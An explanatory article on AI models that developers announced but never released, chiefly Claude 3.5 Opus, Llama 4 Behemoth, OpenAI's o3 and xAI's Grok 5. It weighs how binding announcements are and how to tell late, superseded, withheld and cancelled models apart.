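# AI models that were announced but never released, and what they mean for forecasting and accountability

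## What it means for an AI model to be announced and to be released

An announced AI model is a specific model that its developer has publicly said it will release, with or without a date. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI name future models in documentation, launch posts and remarks by executives. Some of these models are released months late or under another name, and a few are never released. For example, Anthropic promised a Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 and never released it.

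The software industry has long used the word "vaporware" for the extreme case, a product that a company announces long before it exists and releases very late or never. ITPro's *What is vaporware?* tentatively traces the term to the early 1980s, when the software executive Ann Winblad asked about an operating system called Xenix and learned that its developers had abandoned it. ITPro also cautions that a missed launch date does not by itself make a product vaporware.

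When a promised model fails to appear, outsiders have to judge whether the developer could not build it or has simply not shared it, and also whether the developer's promises can be trusted. A developer may have the capability without releasing the model. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and months later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed it as unreleased. A developer can also miss a promised release while selling something better, in which case some people may doubt its promises, though nobody doubts its capability.

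### From a training run to a customer

Developers build and release large models in stages, and they can stop or change course at any stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, they then train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned many patterns but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so dropping a disappointing base model is expensive, but a developer can still drop it, train it for longer or use it for something else.

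Post-training turns the base model into something people would want to use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They typically alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification, though it may never do so. An executive who gives a release date before this process has finished is partly guessing how many more rounds it will take.

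Outsiders may test the model too, as the UK's AI Safety Institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. The developer also has to build a system around the model, with an interface, filters and tools. (GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface.)

Many models then go to a few users before general release. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered private beta at SpaceX and Tesla in June 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. On 8 July, PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported Musk's statement that the public would get it the next day. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software under a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer the same level of capability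 to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It did so with Claude Fable 5, which it launched for general use in June. Alongside it, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for approved organisations.

General availability is the point at which any customer can use a model. A developer can reverse even this step if the model runs on its own servers. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

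In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) divides release into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, open to other software through an interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman's example of a staged release is GPT-2, which OpenAI put out in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Solaiman also distinguishes closed systems from secret ones. Google, for instance, publicised its image generator Imagen while keeping the system closed to outsiders. Readers of such publicity learn that a model exists, but the developer has not yet promised that they will be able to use it.

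### Families, tiers and names without models

Developers usually sell models in families, with a number for the generation and a name for each tier within it. Claude 3 came as Haiku (fast and cheap), Sonnet (mid-range) and Opus (best), and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) recalled that users expected Claude 3.5 to have the same three tiers. Prices also followed the tiers, which helped customers plan.

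A model's tier indicates how it should compare with others in its generation, but very little about what it can do in absolute terms. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, this mid-tier model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the top model of the previous generation. The name "Claude 3.5 Opus" therefore implied a model better than 3.5 Sonnet, but readers could not tell from the name whether Anthropic had trained such a model or even begun to. A developer can name every model in a generation on the day the first one ships, which makes it easy for people to treat the unreleased ones as promised.

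Names and models do not always match one to one. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes a class above Opus in which one underlying model ships under two names, Mythos and Fable. With xAI's Grok 5, one name could refer to any of several models. In November 2025 Musk gave its size as 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In April 2026 he said that the company's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not specify which would become Grok 5, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In August he added that the training would include SpaceX's data from the past 25 years. On this evidence, xAI can give the name "Grok 5" to whichever model it thinks deserves it, which makes the promise of a Grok 5 easier to keep and its fulfilment less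 informative.

### How much an announcement commits the developer

Statements about future models differ a good deal in how far they bind the company behind them. From weakest to strongest:

1. A leak. In early December 2026 people were passing around demonstrations that they attributed to a "Claude Opus 5.6", and Anthropic had not confirmed which model had made them.
2. An executive's hint. On 10 November 2026 Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was no match for Claude Opus 5.5 and suggested that Grok 5 would be, perhaps in two or three months.
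3. A line in documentation. In early October 2024 Anthropic's page of available models listed Claude 3.5 Opus as due "Later this year".
4. A launch post with a date. Anthropic's post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet promised to complete the family with Haiku and Opus models before the end of 2024.
5. A preview with benchmark scores. In April 2025 Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, announced that Llama 4 Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and two other rival models on several science and mathematics benchmarks while it was still in training, in a statement that Willison quoted.

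Roughly, a statement ranks higher when the company stands behind it, when it is specific enough to turn out false, and when retracting it would be awkward for the company. A remark by Musk is one person's estimate, and listeners discount it (in late 2025, the plan was to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026). Customers use documentation pages such as Anthropic's *Models overview* to choose a model, so a line there affects their plans, but the developer can delete it without telling anyone. A launch post is harder to retract because reporters and customers read it the day it comes out and keep copies.

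The order is only a rule of thumb. In late July 2026 Musk expected Grok 4.6 around 7 August and Grok 4.7 some weeks later (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*). An executive's date ten days away is much more definite than "later this year" on an official page. Al-Dahle's preview of Behemoth promised more details but gave no release date, so a strict reader might rank the dated launch post above it. The argument for ranking the preview first is that Meta had publicly made measurable claims about a model that already existed in some form, whereas a launch post can promise a model that nobody has started to train. The date matters more to outsiders who care only about what the developer promised, while the scores matter more to those who want to know about capability.

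Leaks are on the list to mark its lower end. They are not announcements, and neither are press reports about projects that a company has kept to itself. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that senior members of Meta's new Superintelligence Lab had discussed turning away from Behemoth, which was to have open weights, and developing a closed model instead. As BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, was careful to add, these were only discussions. Meta had promised nobody a closed model and would have broken no promise by never building one. The same goes for Opus 5.6. If it never appears, some people on the internet were wrong, and Anthropic owes no explanation. (A leak may still be decent evidence about capability. It just has no bearing on whether the developer keeps its word.)

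### Unreleased models and internally deployed models

When the public cannot use a model, the company that made it may still be using it internally, or may not be using it at all. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that these situations need separate terms. They call a model unreleased if only its developer, or almost only its developer, has access to it. They call a model internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" in the lab, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure. Their list covers AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. A model can be internally deployed whether or not the public can also use it.

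*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues object that this definition excludes models that are used for sensitive work inside a lab and also sold outside it.

The objection holds up well when applied to public models. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. This is machine learning engineering on the company's own models, done with a tool from a product line that customers can buy. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 for large software migrations before its public launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and a launch gives them no reason to stop. Under the exclusive definition,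 such a model stops being internally deployed on the day it goes on sale, even though its work in the lab and the harm it could do there have not changed.

Behemoth is the opposite case, a finished model that nobody uses. Meta completed its training but delayed the release because of poor internal performance, and teams stopped running tests on it after the Superintelligence Lab was announced, according to *The New York Times* as relayed by Analytics India Magazine. From then on Behemoth was unreleased and, as far as outsiders can tell, not internally deployed. The exclusive definition also works poorly here because it counts access as well as use, so a model that staff could open but never do would still qualify as deployed. Charnock and colleagues' definition classifies Behemoth correctly, but they also expect that models reserved for the developer are "very likely" to perform privileged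 tasks, and Behemoth looks like an exception while idle.

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the family, describes Behemoth as a teacher model, which is a model whose outputs a developer uses to train smaller ones (a technique called distillation). Those outputs are training data, and generating training data is on the list of privileged tasks. Behemoth was therefore probably internally deployed while it was still in training, and ceased to be internally deployed some time after it was finished.

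Claude Mythos Preview shows how little of this outsiders can see. Anthropic reported that its staff used the model widely in the later stages of development, and that those who did became about four times as productive on average. *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (Bonifacic, 2026) still described Mythos as unreleased in June, two months after the Glasswing partners had received it, which is reasonable under the "almost only its developer" standard. An ordinary customer could not easily have distinguished Mythos Preview from Behemoth by access alone, since both had names and published test results but neither was for sale. Meta had withheld Behemoth because its results were poor, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of how its capabilities could be misused.

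## Claude 3.5 Opus, listed in documentation and never shipped

Unlike Behemoth and Mythos Preview, Claude 3.5 Opus never had published test scores. Outsiders base their beliefs about it on a promise, a deleted line, remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two conflicting press accounts.

### The promise and the deleted line

On 20 June 2024, at the end of its launch post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". It attached no conditions, such as test results or safety reviews. Both models had the same deadline, but only Haiku shipped, which makes the two useful to compare.

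Anthropic repeated the promise on the models page of its documentation. Willison (2024) compared two versions of that page in *Wayback Machine*. The 8 October version listed both Haiku and Opus as "Later this year", while the 22 October version still listed Haiku that way but no longer mentioned Opus. Willison guessed that Anthropic had cancelled Opus or delayed it for an unpredictable time.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. Willison compared its copy from 8 October with the live page. Without the old copy, a visitor on 22 October could not have known that Opus had ever been on the list. Willison nearly missed this himself, because the Internet Archive was only intermittently available that month and came back just long enough for the check.

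The comparison shows that somebody changed the page sometime in the two weeks between the two versions. Anthropic also announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and may plausibly have removed Opus from the page in the same round of edits, but the copies don't confirm this or give a reason for the removal. Anthropic left the original sentence in the June launch post, where the promise of a 2024 release still appears with no note on what happened.

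### Haiku, promised in the same sentence

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), posted on 22 October, promised Haiku for "later this month" and did not mention 3.5 Opus. Haiku reached customers on 4 November, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Haiku model now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). That was four days after the end of October but eight weeks ahead of the deadline Anthropic had set in June.

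The new Haiku cost about four times as much as the old one and could not yet read images, as The Decoder's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude models with computer skills* (2024) noted. Anthropic had announced the lack of image input in October, but not the price increase. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) described the new model as having "the same cost and speed" as its predecessor, and Willison had also written on 22 October that its price matched. Anthropic's post now mentions only a similar speed, and a note dated 3 December 2024 gives a revised price of $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Old news stories can therefore partly substitute for a web archive, since reporters copy a company's wording on the day and rarely go back to change it.

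Anthropic continued the 3.5 generation with Haiku and kept listing Haiku as a future model. The reason Opus never shipped was therefore probably specific to Opus, and the obvious difference between the two models is size.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, a technical report from October 2024, gives 3.5 Haiku's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, meaning that its training data runs up to that month. Anthropic therefore cannot have finished training Haiku by 20 June, when it promised both Haiku and 3.5 Opus. Since the promise included a model that was at most partly trained, it is not evidence that a trained 3.5 Opus existed in June.

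### Anthropic's explanations in November 2024

Bloomberg asked Anthropic about the missing line in November, for a story that NDTV republished in full. A spokesperson said that removing the line was a marketing decision, so that the website would show only "available and benchmarked models".

Taken literally, the spokesperson's explanation does not fit the page of 22 October, which still listed Haiku although no customer could use it. But Anthropic had published Haiku's benchmark scores that day. The explanation works if a listed model had to be either available or benchmarked, in which case Opus was removed because it had no scores. Anthropic's later conduct fits that reading. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company published a chart in which its new Claude Opus 4.7 fell short of the unreleased Mythos.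 But the spokesperson did not explain why Opus still had no scores four months after the promise.

Asked whether the model would still come out in 2024, the spokesperson pointed to an interview that Amodei had just given. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei declines to give a date but says that "the plan is still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus". Fridman asked whether it would arrive before the video game GTA 6, and Amodei brought up Duke Nukem Forever, a game he remembered as 15 years late. He then objected that only three months had passed since the first 3.5 Sonnet. (It was at least four, since Fridman spoke of the October upgrade as already out.)

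Fridman had also asked why a new Opus was taking so long. Amodei listed the stages that any model goes through and remarked that post-training "often takes effort to get it right", but nothing in his answer was specific to Opus. A little later, Fridman asked why Anthropic had not called the upgraded Sonnet "3.6". Amodei said that a developer starts out meaning to train several sizes together as a family, but some sizes take much longer than others, and meanwhile the developer finds that it can make a better model of a size it already sells. Although he was explaining the names, his answer is also a fair description of how a promised Opus could fall behind a Sonnet that kept improving.

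Reporters treated this as a delay, not a cancellation. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that the model's release had moved from 2024 to "at some point".

### Two accounts of why it did not ship

According to the Bloomberg story, two people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had run into difficulties developing 3.5 Opus. One of them said that after training the model, Anthropic found it did better on evaluations than the old Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run.

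The claim that 3.5 Opus disappointed its makers therefore comes from one unnamed person. Later articles soon repeated it without that qualification. In December 2024 Chang and Ke, writing for DIGITIMES Asia, counted the model among those "failing to meet internal benchmarks", citing reports from The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters. In May 2025 Heise's *AI long-distance runner* cited media reports that Anthropic had struggled for a while with its strongest model. Neither article adds a new source on Opus, and both seem to rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they probably don't confirm the claim independently.

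Beating the old Opus was also a low bar by then. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software, Claude 3 Opus scored 22.2%, the small and cheap Claude 3.5 Haiku 40.6%, and the upgraded Sonnet 49.0%. If a new Opus had kept the old Opus price, five times Sonnet's, it would have had to clearly beat the upgraded Sonnet to be worth buying. Bloomberg's source did not say how the new Opus compared with the upgraded Sonnet.

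The rival account appeared on 11 December 2024. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well". In their telling, Anthropic kept the model back and used it to improve Sonnet in two ways:

- **Synthetic data.** A large model writes tasks and candidate solutions. The developer discards the solutions that fail automatic checks, often has a model grade those that no automatic check can cover, and trains the smaller model on what is left.
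- **Reward modelling.** During reinforcement learning, something has to score the smaller model's answers so that training can favour the good ones. The better the judge, the better the lessons.

Sonnet stays the same size under this procedure, so it costs about as much to run as before but gives better answers. Patel and colleagues asked why Anthropic would then sell the expensive model. If they are right, 3.5 Opus was unreleased but deployed internally, as Behemoth was while it served as a teacher model. But they stated all this as fact and cited no source, not even an anonymous one, so readers have only their firm's reputation to go on.

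Both accounts say that Anthropic finished training the model, but they differ on whether the result was good. Timothy B. Lee compared them a week later in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* and argued that both could be right. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its most powerful model, so customers would evidently pay a lot for something much better. Lee reasoned that if 3.5 Opus had been much better, Anthropic would have sold it at a high price, even if it was also using the model for something else. But a model too weak to sell at its price can still be useful for training other models.

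This settles the motive better than it settles the performance. Patel and colleagues wrote that the model was "scaling appropriately", meaning that it improved about as much as its extra computing power predicted, while Bloomberg's source said that it improved by less than it should have. The two statements can both be true if they use different yardsticks. A model may land exactly where the trend predicts and still disappoint the people who have to pay for running it, and Bloomberg's source did mention cost. But that is a guess at what the source meant. (Which yardstick was right mattered a good deal in the argument of late 2024 over whether larger models were still worth building.)

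### How far Amodei's denial reaches

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Willison dates to 29 January 2025, Amodei wrote that, contrary to "some rumors", Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial that Sonnet was trained on synthetic data from Opus, and most readers probably would too.

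But Anthropic had released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October, and Patel and colleagues had made their claim about the October one. Amodei's next sentence dates Sonnet's training to 9 to 12 months before the essay, between late January and late April 2024, which fits the June version. Elsewhere he says Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, so this also points to June. If he meant only the June version, he was denying something that SemiAnalysis had not claimed, and both could be right.

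Anthropic's technical report on the upgrade helps to some extent. It gives the October version the same knowledge cutoff as the June one, April 2024. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic kept the June model's pretraining and added more post-training, though it could also have pretrained a new model on data with the same end date. In the interview Amodei had put Sonnet's progress down to both pretraining and post-training, without separating the two versions. The scores in the report look more like the work of post-training:

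| Test | June 2024 version | October 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 64% | 78% |
| TAU-bench, airline customer service | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MMLU, with five worked examples (general knowledge) | 88.7% | 88.7% |

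Skill at long practical tasks improved sharply while general knowledge barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had given the same base model more and better practice. The practice material could have come from a larger model, as SemiAnalysis claimed, or from people. It could also have come from Sonnet itself, since Amodei had told Fridman that Anthropic also trains models "against" themselves. The scores are consistent with all three possibilities.

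Opus is supposed to have helped with the upgrade's post-training, much of which presumably happened after April 2024, outside the period that Amodei gave. On the other hand, "in any way" is broad, and Amodei was answering rumours, the best known of which was seven weeks old and concerned the October version. He was also defending a figure of "a few $10M's" for training Sonnet, which would have left out a large part of the cost if Sonnet had learned from a far more expensive model. Finally, he compared Sonnet, in the present tense, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released about a month earlier, and the Sonnet on sale in January 2025 was the upgraded one.

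He seems somewhat more likely to have meant both versions, because a denial that quietly left out the October model would have been accurate but quite misleading. But he used one name for two models and gave dates that fit only the first, so his denial does not clearly refute the SemiAnalysis account.

Even on the broad reading, Amodei denied only that a larger model had helped to train Sonnet, not that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus or that it had turned out badly. In the same essay he wrote that AI companies use their extra chips partly for research, and sometimes for bigger models that are "not yet ready" or that took more than one attempt. He was speaking of the industry and named no model, but he wrote this a month after 3.5 Opus missed its deadline.

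### The next Opus

Anthropic released the next Opus, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, eleven months after the promise and almost five months after the end of 2024. *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) presented it as part of "the next generation" and listed it at the previous Opus's price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, but did not mention 3.5 Opus. Claude Opus 4 took the place in the range intended for 3.5 Opus. The price shows that it belonged to the same tier, but not whether it had anything else in common with the model promised in 2024.

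Anthropic has kept releasing Opus models since then, and launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 at a third of the Opus 4 price, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026). A 3.5 Opus would now be of only historical interest. PromptLayer's *Everything we know* (2024), a software vendor's page on the model, confirmed as late as 4 July 2026 that Anthropic had not released it, and advised teams to treat it as unavailable until an official launch. Anthropic seems never to have announced a cancellation, and neither the company nor its staff appear to have publicly explained what happened to the model.

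### What is documented, reported and unknown

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic promised 3.5 Opus for 2024 | Documented in the launch post by Anthropic |
| Anthropic took it off the models page between 8 and 22 October 2024 | Documented by Willison; a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had removed such wording |
| Anthropic still planned a release in November 2024 | Amodei, on the record, on the Lex Fridman Podcast |
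| Anthropic finished training it | Reported by one unnamed person, in the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, and by Patel and colleagues, who cite no source |
| It improved too little for its size and cost | Reported by the same unnamed person; Patel and colleagues disagree |
| It helped to train the October Sonnet | Reported by Patel and colleagues; Amodei probably meant to deny it |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows when the company gave up on the model, or whether it made a single decision to do so. Amodei may have been sincere about the plan he described in November, and the company may have let it lapse as it developed Claude 4. Outsiders also don't know how 3.5 Opus compared with the upgraded Sonnet, or whether Anthropic discarded the model, trained it further or built some of it into Claude Opus 4.

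## Cancelled, replaced or late: the kinds of missing release

Anthropic never explained what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus, so people can reasonably describe its absence in different ways. They might say that Anthropic cancelled it and later built something else, or that Claude Opus 4 was the promised model, released five months late with a new number. Whether they call the model cancelled or late affects what they conclude about the company, because a cancelled model may be one that Anthropic could not build.

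### Five outcomes and a test

An announced model that customers were expecting can meet any of five outcomes:

- Late: the developer has missed the date it gave, but still says that it will release the model or has since done so.
- Superseded: the developer has released another model in its place, under another name.
- Withheld: the developer has finished the model and is choosing not to make it generally available, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.
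- Cancelled: the developer has given up on releasing the model and has put nothing in its place.
- Cancelled and then restored: the developer said publicly that it would not release the model, and then released it after all.

A model can pass from one of these states to another, so any classification needs a date. For a given day, one can ask the following questions in order and stop at the first that gets a yes:

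1. Can any customer use a model with the announced name? If so, it is no longer missing. It was cancelled and then restored if the developer had publicly dropped it along the way, and late if it only missed its date.
2. Has the developer released a different model that fills the same place in its range? Then the announced model is superseded.
3. Does the developer still say that it will release the model? Then it is late if a promised date has passed, and otherwise just pending.
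4. Has the developer finished the model, without giving up on ever releasing it? Then it is withheld.

If every answer is no, the model is cancelled.

Anyone can check whether a model is on sale and whether its developer still promises it. But usually only people inside the company know whether it has finished a model or given up on it, and sometimes they have not decided. Developers rarely announce a cancellation, so outsiders often cannot answer question 4 and may have to wait until the developer releases something that clearly answers question 2. For Claude 3.5 Opus, this took seven months from the day Willison noticed the missing line.

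### Llama 4 Behemoth

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models with open weights, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth. According to Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 Herd*, Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, about five times as many as Maverick. Only 288 billion are active at once because Behemoth is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through a small part of the model.

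In the post, Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on tests such as MATH-500 (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, added that the early version of Behemoth fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two accounts are compatible because Meta had limited its broadest claim to non-reasoning models, but anyone who read only the headline claims would have ranked Behemoth too high.

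Meta wrote that it was "not yet releasing" Behemoth because the model was still training, which implied a release but set no date. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was slightly more explicit that month, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had announced four models and released two, and that Behemoth was "coming up". He also said that Meta was still trying to work out how an ordinary developer could use such a large model.

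The fourth model was Llama 4 Reasoning. Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* reported that Zuckerberg had said people would hear about it within a month. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) noted that Meta had put up a "coming soon" page for it. In the interview, Zuckerberg said only that a reasoning model would come out "at some point". He also mentioned a fifth model, a small one internally called Little Llama, which he expected "over the next few months".

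By mid-May, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth first to June and then to "fall or later", as its engineers struggled to improve it enough (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* cites the same newspaper's report that staff worried the model would not live up to Meta's public claims about it. The release dates were internal, and Nusca pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to one, so Behemoth was never late by the company's public statements.

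In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had stopped testing the finished Behemoth model and might abandon it. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed and that "we haven't released everything we've developed historically" (quoted in Siegler's *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*). The statement does not mention Behemoth, and it is consistent with Meta either quietly shelving the model or releasing it the next week.

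On 30 July Zuckerberg opened Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) by telling investors about "good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2" and the generation of models to follow. He did not mention Behemoth in these remarks. Someone applying the test the next day would have found that Behemoth had not been released or replaced, that there was no recent promise of it, and that anonymous reports described it as finished. The best answer would have been "withheld", with low confidence. The answer would have been much the same six months later, when the technical notes, *The Llama 4 Herd*, still described Behemoth as a "previewed teacher model".

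On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Lab. *Life After Llama*, also from DeepLearning.AI, calls it Meta's first AI model in a year. If so, Meta had by then failed to release five models that it or Zuckerberg had mentioned between April and July 2025: Behemoth, Llama 4 Reasoning, Little Llama, Llama 4.1 and Llama 4.2. None of them seems to have come out since, and in August 2026 Meta's download page still presented Scout and Maverick as the latest Llama models.

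Muse Spark may or may not count as Behemoth's replacement. It took over as Meta's best model, and Fortune (2026) described it as the most tangible product so far of the reorganisation that followed Llama 4. But Meta called it "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). It is also a closed model, so it was no substitute for developers who were waiting to download Behemoth's weights.

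"Cancelled" seems the better word, since free weights set Llama apart from its closed rivals. Zuckerberg also said that the Muse family would include new open models, and a large enough one could change this verdict. Glenn Lockwood, an outside researcher who keeps notes on Llama 4, likewise records that Behemoth was "aborted" because it performed poorly, though Meta appears never to have said so. The case became reasonably clear only a year after the preview, and the classification still depends on what one thinks Meta had promised.

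### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced that it was cancelling the release of its reasoning model o3, then reversed the decision within two months. It had previewed o3 in December 2024. (OpenAI skipped the name o2 to avoid confusion with the telecoms company, so the gap in numbering does not indicate an unreleased model.) A smaller version, o3-mini, came out at the end of January 2025. A few days later OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which ran on a version of o3. Some paying customers were therefore already using a form of o3, though they could not yet choose it as a model.

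On 12 February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a roadmap on X (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, its last model without built-in reasoning, followed by GPT-5, a system that would combine much of the company's technology, "including o3". OpenAI would "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model". Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would arrive, Altman answered "weeks / months".

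Altman presented this as a simplification, since users disliked choosing from a long menu of models. But Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, called the post a "positive spin on what looks like a major retreat" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*). Marcus was talking about GPT-5, not o3. Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a much larger model trained in the old way.

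Altman changed course on 4 April, writing in a post that Willison also kept that OpenAI would release o3 and a newer small model, o4-mini, "after all, probably in a couple of weeks", and GPT-5 "in a few months". The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* lists the reasons Altman gave: combining everything into one system was harder than OpenAI had expected, GPT-5 could turn out much better than first planned, and the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand.

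This time OpenAI kept to its dates. It released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, twelve days after the post, and GPT-5 on 7 August, four months after the post. GPT-5 combined a fast model for easy questions, a reasoning model for hard ones and a router to choose between them. OpenAI described the reasoning model as the successor to o3, so by then it had apparently dropped the plan to put o3 itself into GPT-5.

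Under the test, o3 was pending until 12 February, cancelled for the next seven weeks, and restored when it went on sale. Outsiders could classify it throughout because Altman kept announcing the plan, but the plan was not very stable. Anyone who crossed o3 off their list on 13 February correctly reported the company's intention but was wrong about what it would do. o3 is the only model discussed so far that its developer openly cancelled, and also the only one that came back. One case can't support a rule, but this one suggests that an explicit cancellation of a working model is weaker evidence than it sounds. The developer can easily reverse the decision, and customers seldom object when it does.

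### Grok 5, and Grok 3.5 before it

xAI had skipped an announced model before Grok 5. In late April 2025 Musk wrote that subscribers would get an early beta of Grok 3.5 the following week. It did not come, and in June he wondered in public whether to call the model Grok 4 instead. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and never released a Grok 3.5. Grok 3.5 was therefore announced and then skipped. It counts as superseded, though xAI may have done no more than change the number.

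Musk soon began giving dates for Grok 5:

| When he spoke | Expected release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Before the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Missed |
| Summer 2026 | Before the end of 2026, after Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | Not released by early December |
| 10 November 2026 | Might beat Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months, so by January or February 2027 | Still open |

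The third date comes from CometAPI, a company that sells access to models, which in August called it the latest public target. The November remark is looser than the others because it estimates when Grok 5 might beat a rival rather than when it would be released. Still, each time, the model was supposedly no more than five months away.

Musk first described Grok 5 in detail at an investment conference in November 2025. According to 凤凰网, he gave it about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) and said it would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure. In March 2026, with three weeks or less left in the quarter promised for Grok 5's release, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Fortune (2026) reported this a month after SpaceX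 bought the company and after many staff had gradually left.

xAI then put out a series of intermediate models. At the end of June, as IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported, Musk said that the company would release a model trained entirely from scratch every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.5 followed in July. It was built on a base model of 1.5 trillion parameters, a quarter of the size that Musk had given for Grok 5 and half that of Grok 4, so it was evidently not Grok 5 under a more modest name. Grok 4.7 was out by late October.

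Grok 4.8 has taken longer. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that on 10 November, the day of the remark about Opus 5.5, Musk said the model had only just entered reinforcement learning and that he was not impressed with its current state. He partly blamed a rewrite of the company's training software, which 凤凰网 reports took six to eight months. In early December, five months after the promise of a new model every month, xAI had moved from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8, and several versions of 4.8 were still in beta.

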